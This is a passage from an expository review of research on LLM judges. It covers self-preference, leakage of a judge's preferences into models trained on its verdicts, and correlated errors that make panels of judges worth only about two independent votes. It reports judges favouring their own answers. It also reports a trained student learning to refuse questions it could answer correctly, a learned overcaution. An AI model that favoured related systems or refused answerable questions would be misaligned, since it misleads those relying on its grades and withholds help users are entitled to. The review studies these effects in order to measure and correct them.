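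Human labels did reveal the problem. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and had people choose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. The gap was 18.3 points when the prompt included a debiasing instruction. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

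### What a student takes from its grader

Developers also use judges during training, to reward a model for good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes the trained model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, two small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

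Mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with only 3 points on new questions.

Mistakes about a whole category did carry over from judge to student. At a strict setting, one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, its Llama student refused to answer 98 percent of the former-state capital questions it had answered correctly before training, none of which were in the training set. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

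To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The student refused 5 percent of the questions about former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90 percent when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because all five were uncertain about the same answers.

If one of these judges evaluated its student by the same rules, it would approve of the refusals. At the strict setting, the judges accepted between 13 and 45 percent of correct answers about former states, so a correct answer would score less on average than the half point given for "I don't know". Overall accuracy and the rate of refusals would not reveal the problem either, because both were similar for students whose grader had rejected answers at random. Finding the problem required checking the students' answers against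 correct ones, separately for each type of question.

Yet the remedy did not necessarily require an outside grader. Yue and Vance also rewarded students for giving an answer that had appeared in at least 20 of their own 32 earlier attempts. On average, these students did almost as well as students trained with an answer key, and they refused only 9 to 11 percent of the questions about former-state capitals. The method worked in five of six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, the student was overconfident, and the researchers needed some labelled questions to find a better threshold.

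A student model can also become more accurate than its teacher. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, models with an average accuracy of 75.1 percent reached 82.5 percent after training on labels from smaller models, which were right 79.2 percent of the time. The students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. So training passes on some of a teacher's mistakes, but not all of them.

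### Ability, older models and multiple choice

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still doubt that shared training is the cause. The questions that capable models miss tend to be hard, and often have one especially tempting wrong option. Models with no shared training might choose it too. Neither the 33 percent baseline on Helm nor CAPA accounts for this, since both treat all wrong options as equally attractive.

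Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They controlled for ability by holding accuracy constant, and for tempting options by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers coincided. Their measure of similarity was based on how well a compression program could shrink two models' replies to unrelated prompts together. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average partial correlation was −0.216, a modest association that ability and tempting options do not explain.

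For the candidate's score, the cause makes no difference. A judge that falls for a tempting option will pass a candidate that does the same, whatever either of them read in training. The cause does matter for the choice of remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two evaluators are both wrong into a part due to their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and a part due to the correlation between their errors, ρ:

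**both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

In the opening example, ρ is 0.51. Replacing the judge with an equally accurate one whose correlation with the candidate is 0.41 would reduce the share of questions both get wrong from 18 to 16 percent. A judge with half as many errors would reduce it to at most 10 percent, whatever the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly.

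The models that Kim, Goel and Li tested are now well behind the best. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeated the comparison with 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.528 within a family and 0.459 across families. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. Newer models therefore still share errors, and most of the correlation remains even between families. But a more accurate judge can inflate scores less. The best model was right on 92.3 percent of the easier questions and 85.0 percent of MMLU-Pro. If it marked answers by whether they matched its own, it could raise a score by at most about 8 points on the easier questions and 15 on MMLU-Pro.

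Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more similar than they are. Two models that favour the letter A when they guess will share wrong answers for that reason alone. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference among 24 models, but the result depended mainly on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

Models also make correlated errors when they don't choose from a list of answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less, and models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between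 0.74 and 0.82. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

The most relevant recent test is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared four judges using written rubrics: three current LLMs and Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was confident and its verdict differed from the human label, the LLM judges gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been 50.3 percent. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the four judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

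Some of those labels may be mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, and a confident verdict shared by several judges is a likely place to find one. On five of the six sets with several human raters, the judges matched the labels about as well as individual raters matched one another, so noisy labels could explain much of the pattern. The exception was essays by English learners, where the weighted kappa was 0.50 for a human rater against the other raters, 0.38 between judges, and 0.18 between judges and the human labels. All four judges marked these essays lower than people did, which could not be detected from the judges' agreement with each other.

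## Whether favouring related systems is bias or recognition of quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may have written the best answers. It may also be unable to tell which answers are right, since a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the correct solution and may then choose wrong answers, whoever wrote them. Any of these can give the judge's own answers a high win rate, so the win rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the judge is biased.

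### The 2024 experiment on self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. To measure self-preference, the researchers showed a model one of its own summaries beside one from another source and asked which was better. To measure self-recognition, they asked which of the two the model had written. Each score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation.

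GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 100 percent. If one model gives its own summary a 70 percent chance of being better and the other gives its own 50 percent, the total is 120 percent, so at least one must be overrating itself, though the total doesn't show which. Llama's scores mostly reflected the order of the summaries, since it reversed 89 percent of its choices when that order changed.

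The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90 percent of the time, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, followed the same trend. These results are consistent with a link between the two, but they don't prove that recognition causes the preference.

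In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. Later results on labels conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels changed the scores of identical work, although self-preference without labels was not significant after controlling for quality and strictness. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Evaluators usually hide the names, so labels can't explain self-preference in ordinary use.

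Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for the true quality of the summaries. A reader's comment on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggested how a judge could favour its own work without recognising it. A judge that marks an answer by comparing it with the one it would give will usually approve its own work, because two runs of the same model tend to give similar answers.

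### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for quality by bringing in other judges. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same pairs of answers, and their combined verdict serves as the "gold judgment". The researchers call their measure the DBG score:

**DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them**

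On 500 open-ended instructions, the gold judges gave Qwen2.5 72B a win rate of 54.5 percent against Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave itself 52.3 percent and Llama gave Qwen 50.0 percent, so by this measure Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself a little. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, overrated themselves more, by 12.4 and 14.6 points, when they judged each other's answers and their own.

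A low win rate doesn't rule out self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

Style explains part of the preference. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 18.7 points against the 70B version. The score fell to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style.

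A serious weakness of the DBG score is that guessing can look like self-preference. A judge that picks answers at random gives itself a 50 percent win rate, however bad its own answers are. If the gold judges give it 8 percent, its DBG score is the difference, 42 points. The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 41.7 against Llama 3.1 70B. That could be extreme self-preference or no ability to judge at all, and the score can't distinguish them. For a model whose answers usually win, guessing lowers the score and can hide a real preference.

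### Comparing answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, quality gives a judge no reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

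When asked to compare the same two answers twice, a judge that gives consistent verdicts will choose its own answer both times more often than a judge whose verdicts vary, so the researchers subtracted a baseline. To measure it, they gave the judge pairs of equal answers from two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times.

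Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs and the target in 43.4 percent, a difference of about 31 points in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3 percent and the target in 42.2 percent, a difference of 23 points against itself. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. The average over all twenty was less than 2 points in their own favour. The figures for four of the models mean little, because those models did barely better than chance even when one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other.

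Yang and colleagues' baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they write that it does. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself, so it chooses its own answer every time. In pairs from other models, the target is the longer answer about half the time, so the baseline is 50 percent. The judge appears to favour itself by 50 points, even though it would treat any other answer of that length the same way.

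The answers treated as equal are also only approximately equal. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The main results held when the researchers varied that margin from 0 to 0.75, and three human experts agreed with the classification of 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult pairs.

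### Swapping in another model's mistake

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming whose answers a program or an answer key can check. It studied the pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 percent of the time.

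The two figures are compatible because the model seldom missed a question that its rival got right. Suppose that in 100 pairs where only one answer is right, the model's own answer is right in 95, and it chooses that answer every time. If it also chooses its own answer in four of the other five, 96 percent of its votes for itself are correct, even though it has chosen its own answer in 80 percent of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

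The 86 percent could reflect bias, or the judge may have been unable to determine why the right answer was right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The judge then compared the replacement with the same better answer.

**excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer**

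The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control. The table shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the published figures.

| Judge and test | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
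| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

(These figures average the probabilities that a judge gave to each option, so Qwen's 54.1 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 86 percent, which counted its verdicts.)

The first row explains the puzzling result for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which was guessing and did not favour its own answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that the older methods measured remained after the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

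On mathematics, the control removed an average of 98.8 percent of measured self-preference, but only 63 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. The average was so high partly because some judges chose their own mistakes less often than other models' mistakes, which offset the judges that favoured their own. The self-preference that remained tended to be larger for larger models. DBG scores show the opposite pattern, probably in large part because small models guess.

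GPT-4's result probably doesn't show a bias against its own summaries. The summaries that replaced them came from three newer models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, and could have been better than GPT-4's even though both had lost to the same rival.

The control also removes errors that the judge shares with the other model. If both learned the same falsehood, the judge will choose the false answer whichever of them wrote it, and its excess self-preference will be zero. Subtracting these errors is right for the question Roytburg and colleagues asked, which was whether a judge treats its own mistakes specially. But the errors still make a ranking of candidates less fair, which matters to anyone relying on the judge.

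Asking the judge to reason before it answers is a popular remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. With the swap control, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5 7B's excess on general knowledge from 10.3 points to −4.8 but raised it on mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9. Yang and colleagues got better results by having the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then using the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in four models that had strongly favoured themselves.

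### Whether explicit criteria remove the effect

A checklist leaves a judge less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as whether an answer obeyed a ban on commas or whether code for a programming problem passed a particular test. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as passed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

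On the simple instructions, the effect was small. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the median was 1.07 and only two were statistically significant. On code, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so this was a large multiple of a small error rate.

GPT-5 writes good code, so its remaining failures may be unusually hard to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest one. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the result.

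GPT-5 might still miss a failure in its own code because of a blind spot rather than favouritism. If it misinterpreted a problem when writing the code, it could make the same mistake when judging it, while the other eleven judges easily detected the failure. Distinguishing the two explanations would require having GPT-5 judge another model's code with the same bug.

Judges showed much more self-preference when they compared answers in pairs than when they used a checklist, but asking for one overall score worked about as well as a checklist. The judges received the same criteria in every format, so the improvement seems to come from grading one answer at a time. A majority vote of five judges from different model families also reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

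On HealthBench, where many criteria call for judgment, self-preference was large enough to change a ranking. After correcting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than a majority vote of five judges did, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The larger of two Llama judges gave itself no extra points. Self-preference was especially strong on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and weaker on criteria about following instructions. Precise criteria seem to help, but the results on code show that judges can treat systems unequally even when a criterion has an objectively correct verdict.

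### When two models learn from the same data

Chen, Wang and colleagues report one apparent way to stop models favouring their own answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 UltraChat conversations. Each model judged its own answers and the other's before and after the training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's win rate, according to Llama | 44.4% | 45.8% |
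| Llama's win rate, according to the gold judges | 33.9% | 43.7% |
| **Llama's DBG score** | **10.5** | **2.1** |
| Qwen's win rate, according to Qwen | 68.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen's win rate, according to the gold judges | 66.1% | 56.3% |
| **Qwen's DBG score** | **2.1** | **1.1** |

Self-preference fell in both models, and the researchers suggest that shared data brought their answers and their judgments closer together. But Llama's rating of itself hardly changed, and its self-preference score fell because the gold judges rated its answers higher. The score of a judge that chose at random would also have fallen, from 16.1 to 6.3 points, simply because the two models had become more evenly matched.

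A less welcome possibility is that self-preference shrinks because a judge starts to favour its rival as much as itself, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test. Suppose that before the training, each judge gives its own answers 0.6 points too many for their familiar style and gives its rival's answers nothing extra. Both models then learn a common style from the shared data, and each judge gives 0.6 extra points to both models' answers. Self-preference has disappeared, but both judges are now biased against a third model that writes differently. Before the training, neither judge was biased against that model when comparing it with the judge's rival. If the two judges form a panel, they will also agree more closely.

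Judges in the preference leakage experiments favoured candidates trained on the judges' own outputs, which makes it plausible that judges are biased towards related systems. Such a bias would also weaken the common precaution of reserving one model for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests this precaution but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias anyway.

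An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would collect a fixed set of answers from the two trained models and from outside models that never saw the shared data, and have people rate them without knowing their source. The original and the retrained judges would grade the same answers, so that no change in the answers could affect the result. If the training makes judges fairer, their verdicts should move closer to the human ratings in every comparison. If it gives them a shared bias, each retrained judge should favour the other's answers over those of the outside models more than it did before retraining, relative to the human ratings. A second pair of models, trained on separate data, would show how much of the change came from training in general.

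### Which claims of bias survive

With these controls, the evidence doesn't support the general claim that LLM judges favour their own work, but it does support the narrower claim that some do. In a stricter version of the swap test, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. The judge's belief in that conclusion applies to both answers, and only the reasoning and wording differ. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and programming, three of eleven judges still clearly preferred their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight were at or below zero. The three models that preferred their own version are all from 2024, so the result shows that real self-preference can occur but doesn't show how common it is among current models.

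Claims that judges favour models from their own family also need caution. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for answers from three models with human scores for the same answers. After the researchers subtracted the human scores and the average effect among judges from other families, the preference for family members was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, and none of the three results differed significantly from zero. Subtracting the human scores helps separate favouritism from differences in quality, but subtracting the outside judges' average effect would also hide any favouritism those judges shared.

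On open-ended work, most of the controls rely on other LLM judges to say what quality is. With gold judges, the measure is really

**measured bias = judge's extra credit − gold judges' extra credit**

If a judge scores its own answers 0.6 points too high and the gold judges score them 0.4 too high, the measured bias is only 0.2. If the gold judges instead penalise the style and score the answers 0.4 too low, the measured bias is 1.0. Pombal and colleagues note that their five-judge reference on HealthBench includes every family under test, so it probably understates self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that their gold judgment agreed with human choices on 74 percent of a sample. Overall win rates differed by no more than 3 points, which supports findings of large effects but not a DBG score of 2, since that falls within the 3-point margin.

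The same problem affects comparisons of "equal" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be biased against itself by 23 points, but the answers counted as equal only because GPT-5 and Gemini rated them so. If those two overrated Claude's answers, the answers they matched with Claude's were better, and Claude was right to choose them. An answer key can settle this in mathematics, and running the code can settle it in programming. For advice, essays and summaries, someone has to establish which answer is better without relying on judges that may share the bias being measured.

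## Whether different evaluators make independent errors

Several of the controls for self-preference used a panel of LLM judges from different developers to decide which answer was better. Such a panel can correct its members' mistakes only when the judges make different ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, and the votes are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is. As the group grows, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100 percent if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it.

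With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, this is 78 percent. With nine voters it rises to 90 percent, and with 25 to 98 percent.

Voters who never influence each other can still fail to be independent. LLM judges usually grade separately, but they read the same answers and may have been trained on the same text. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of independence, and which one applies depends on circumstances such as the evidence all the voters see.

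Suppose three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each judge gets 90 percent of them right. The rest are misleading, and each judge gets 10 percent of those right. Within each type of question, the judges' errors are independent. Each judge is right 70 percent of the time overall. A panel of nine deciding by majority vote gets 75 percent right, compared with 90 percent if the judges' errors were independent across all questions. No larger panel can do better, because the majority is nearly always wrong about the misleading questions.

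The example illustrates what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Condorcet's theorem requires both at once. Each judge is competent over the full set of questions, but the judges' errors are correlated. The errors are independent if we count only the misleading questions, but each judge does worse than a coin toss on those.

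### The effective number of votes

The formula for a panel's effective number of votes, the number of independent judges it is worth, follows from how much averaging reduces error. Let every judge's error have the same variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of k errors then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent errors would have variance v/n. The two are equal when

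**n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)**

For right-or-wrong verdicts, an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation raises this number toward a limit of 1 / 0.391 = 2.56.

| Judges (average correlation 0.391) | Effective votes |
|---|---|
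| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

In the example with misleading questions, ρ is 0.57, so the nine judges' votes are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. This effective number describes the random error in a panel's average and does not translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. Each judge classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs, divided equally between low, medium and high levels of human disagreement.

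All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. With independent errors, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its judges had made independent errors. Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label and each of the three levels of human disagreement, then simulated votes by drawing each judge's label independently from those frequencies. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for the real majority, which barely beat the best single judge, Qwen3 32B, at 71.8 percent.

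All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 9.1 percent of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous labels would have been wrong.

Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within the two families that had two judges each. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). This fits Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that models with no known connection can choose the same wrong answers. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

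More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Another standard method, which infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7 percent. Weights based on the correlations between judges gave 72.4 percent, but on a second dataset they cut accuracy from 88.7 to 86.2 percent. Weighting could not correct the 51 items that every judge missed, because none of the votes on those items were correct.

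Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2 percent.

### Ambiguous items and simulated people

Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. If 45 people choose one label, 40 choose another and 15 choose the third, a judge that agrees with the 40 is counted as wrong. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, the most common human label had less than half the votes. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. That assumption is doubtful for items like these, so the panel probably gave a reasonable answer more than 72 percent of the time.

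Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still 2.67. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where each item has one answer marked as better. The effective number of votes there was 1.99, and the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time. Independent judges would be expected to be right 99.5 percent of the time.

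The comparison with people is less convincing. Kohli reports that human panels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the LLM judges. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, so the simulated raters had none of the personal habits that real panel members carry from one item to the next. The majority of the same hundred labels also defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of the crowd made would count as correct. The figures may be roughly right for strangers chosen at random, but they are weak evidence about colleagues who trained together.

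Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They treated the most common human label as the correct answer and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on three collections of items. Using more and newer judges had not made the panel noticeably more independent.

They then compared the panel's votes with the full distribution of human answers. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent between three labels, an ideal panel would split its votes in the same proportions. The 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as two to four randomly chosen human labels would (2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 on the three collections). They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the highest figure only from 3.8 to 4.0.

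This test avoids treating a minority opinion as a mistake. But if all 32 judges correctly named the most common label, their unanimous answer would fail to reproduce the human split. The test is therefore better suited to predicting how people would divide than to finding the right answer.

### Asking one model several times

A cheaper way to form a panel is to ask the same model repeatedly with random sampling on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult to judge. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore worth little more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 or 1.4. These correlations are higher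 than Kohli's because they are between votes from the same model.

To predict how accurate such a jury would be, Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model. It gives each question its own probability q that a vote on it will be right. The average of q is p, the accuracy of a single vote, and its spread depends on ρ:

**q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1**

If ρ is close to 1, then q is close to 0 or 1 for most questions, so extra votes mostly repeat the first. If ρ is close to 0, then q is nearly the same for every question, and the jury behaves as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

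Predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on a second benchmark, PandaLM. With the correction, the median errors were 0.8 and 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same juries' votes, so the close fit is better evidence for their description of the errors than that their method can predict a new jury's accuracy.

For Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3 percent with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. If the five votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43 percent, because each vote was right less than half the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts this drop for independent votes, so correlation between poor judges can make their majority vote more accurate than it would otherwise be.

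Yang and colleagues also formed juries from different models, which did worse than independence would predict as well.

### Testing for more than shared difficulty

Judges' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are hard for everyone. Kuai and colleagues designed an audit to find shared errors beyond that. They had 18 models from six families answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, then examined the models two at a time:

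1. **Difficulty.** They measured the difficulty of each question by the share of the other 16 models that missed it.
2. **Expected joint failures.** They estimated each model's chance of missing a question of that difficulty and multiplied the two probabilities.
3. **Excess joint failures.** They subtracted the expected rate from the observed one, giving easy questions more weight because two capable models should seldom both miss them.
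4. **Matching wrong answers.** On the questions that both models missed, they checked whether the two chose the same wrong option more often than its popularity among the other models would predict.
5. **Chance.** They simulated independent models to see how large an excess could arise by luck.

If two models each miss 10 percent of questions at some level of difficulty and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same question about 1 percent of the time. If this happens 4 percent of the time, the excess is 3 percentage points before weighting.

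The audit found that models shared more errors than expected, both within and between model families. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different developers, were among the models that chose the same wrong options unusually often.

Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge answers to other questions. For each judge and candidate, they calculated the share of approved answers that were correct. This share tended to be lower when the judge and candidate had more excess joint failures. The rank correlation between the excess and the drop in the share was 0.51 on law and business questions and 0.44 on mathematics. The measure based on matching wrong answers gave similar results.

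This suggests that judges are more lenient towards candidates whose mistakes they share, but other explanations are possible. A weak candidate gives more wrong answers, so a judge is likely to approve more of them even if the two have no special connection. The result for joint failures also depended on giving easy questions extra weight. Without it, the two correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.03.

The audit can't detect an error that all 18 models share. If they have all learned the same falsehood, then when any two are compared, a question about it looks difficult because the other 16 miss it. Both models missing it is then the expected result, so the audit finds no excess of shared errors.

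Knowing which judges were related also did little to improve the panel. On 500 new questions, a majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7 percent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1 percent, and also accounting for their shared errors raised it to 88.2 percent.

### Judges and models' descriptions of themselves

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether judges share mistaken ideas about good behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a June 2026 study by Juan Manuel Contreras, may provide an example of such shared mistakes. The 25 models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. Three LLM judges and 151 people then rated the models' replies to ordinary requests.

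The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with what they ask, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. No judge rated models from its own company, so favouritism towards itself or closely related models does not explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. That correlation also remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the replies. Models from different developers may have learned a similar idea of a helpful assistant and used it both to describe themselves and to judge others.

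The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.042), without a correction for multiple tests. The questionnaire covered five traits, and if these were independent, chance would produce at least one difference this large about one time in five. On the other four traits, the correlations between the models' descriptions and the judges' ratings ranged from −0.11 to 0.20. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

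### Panels and the best single judge

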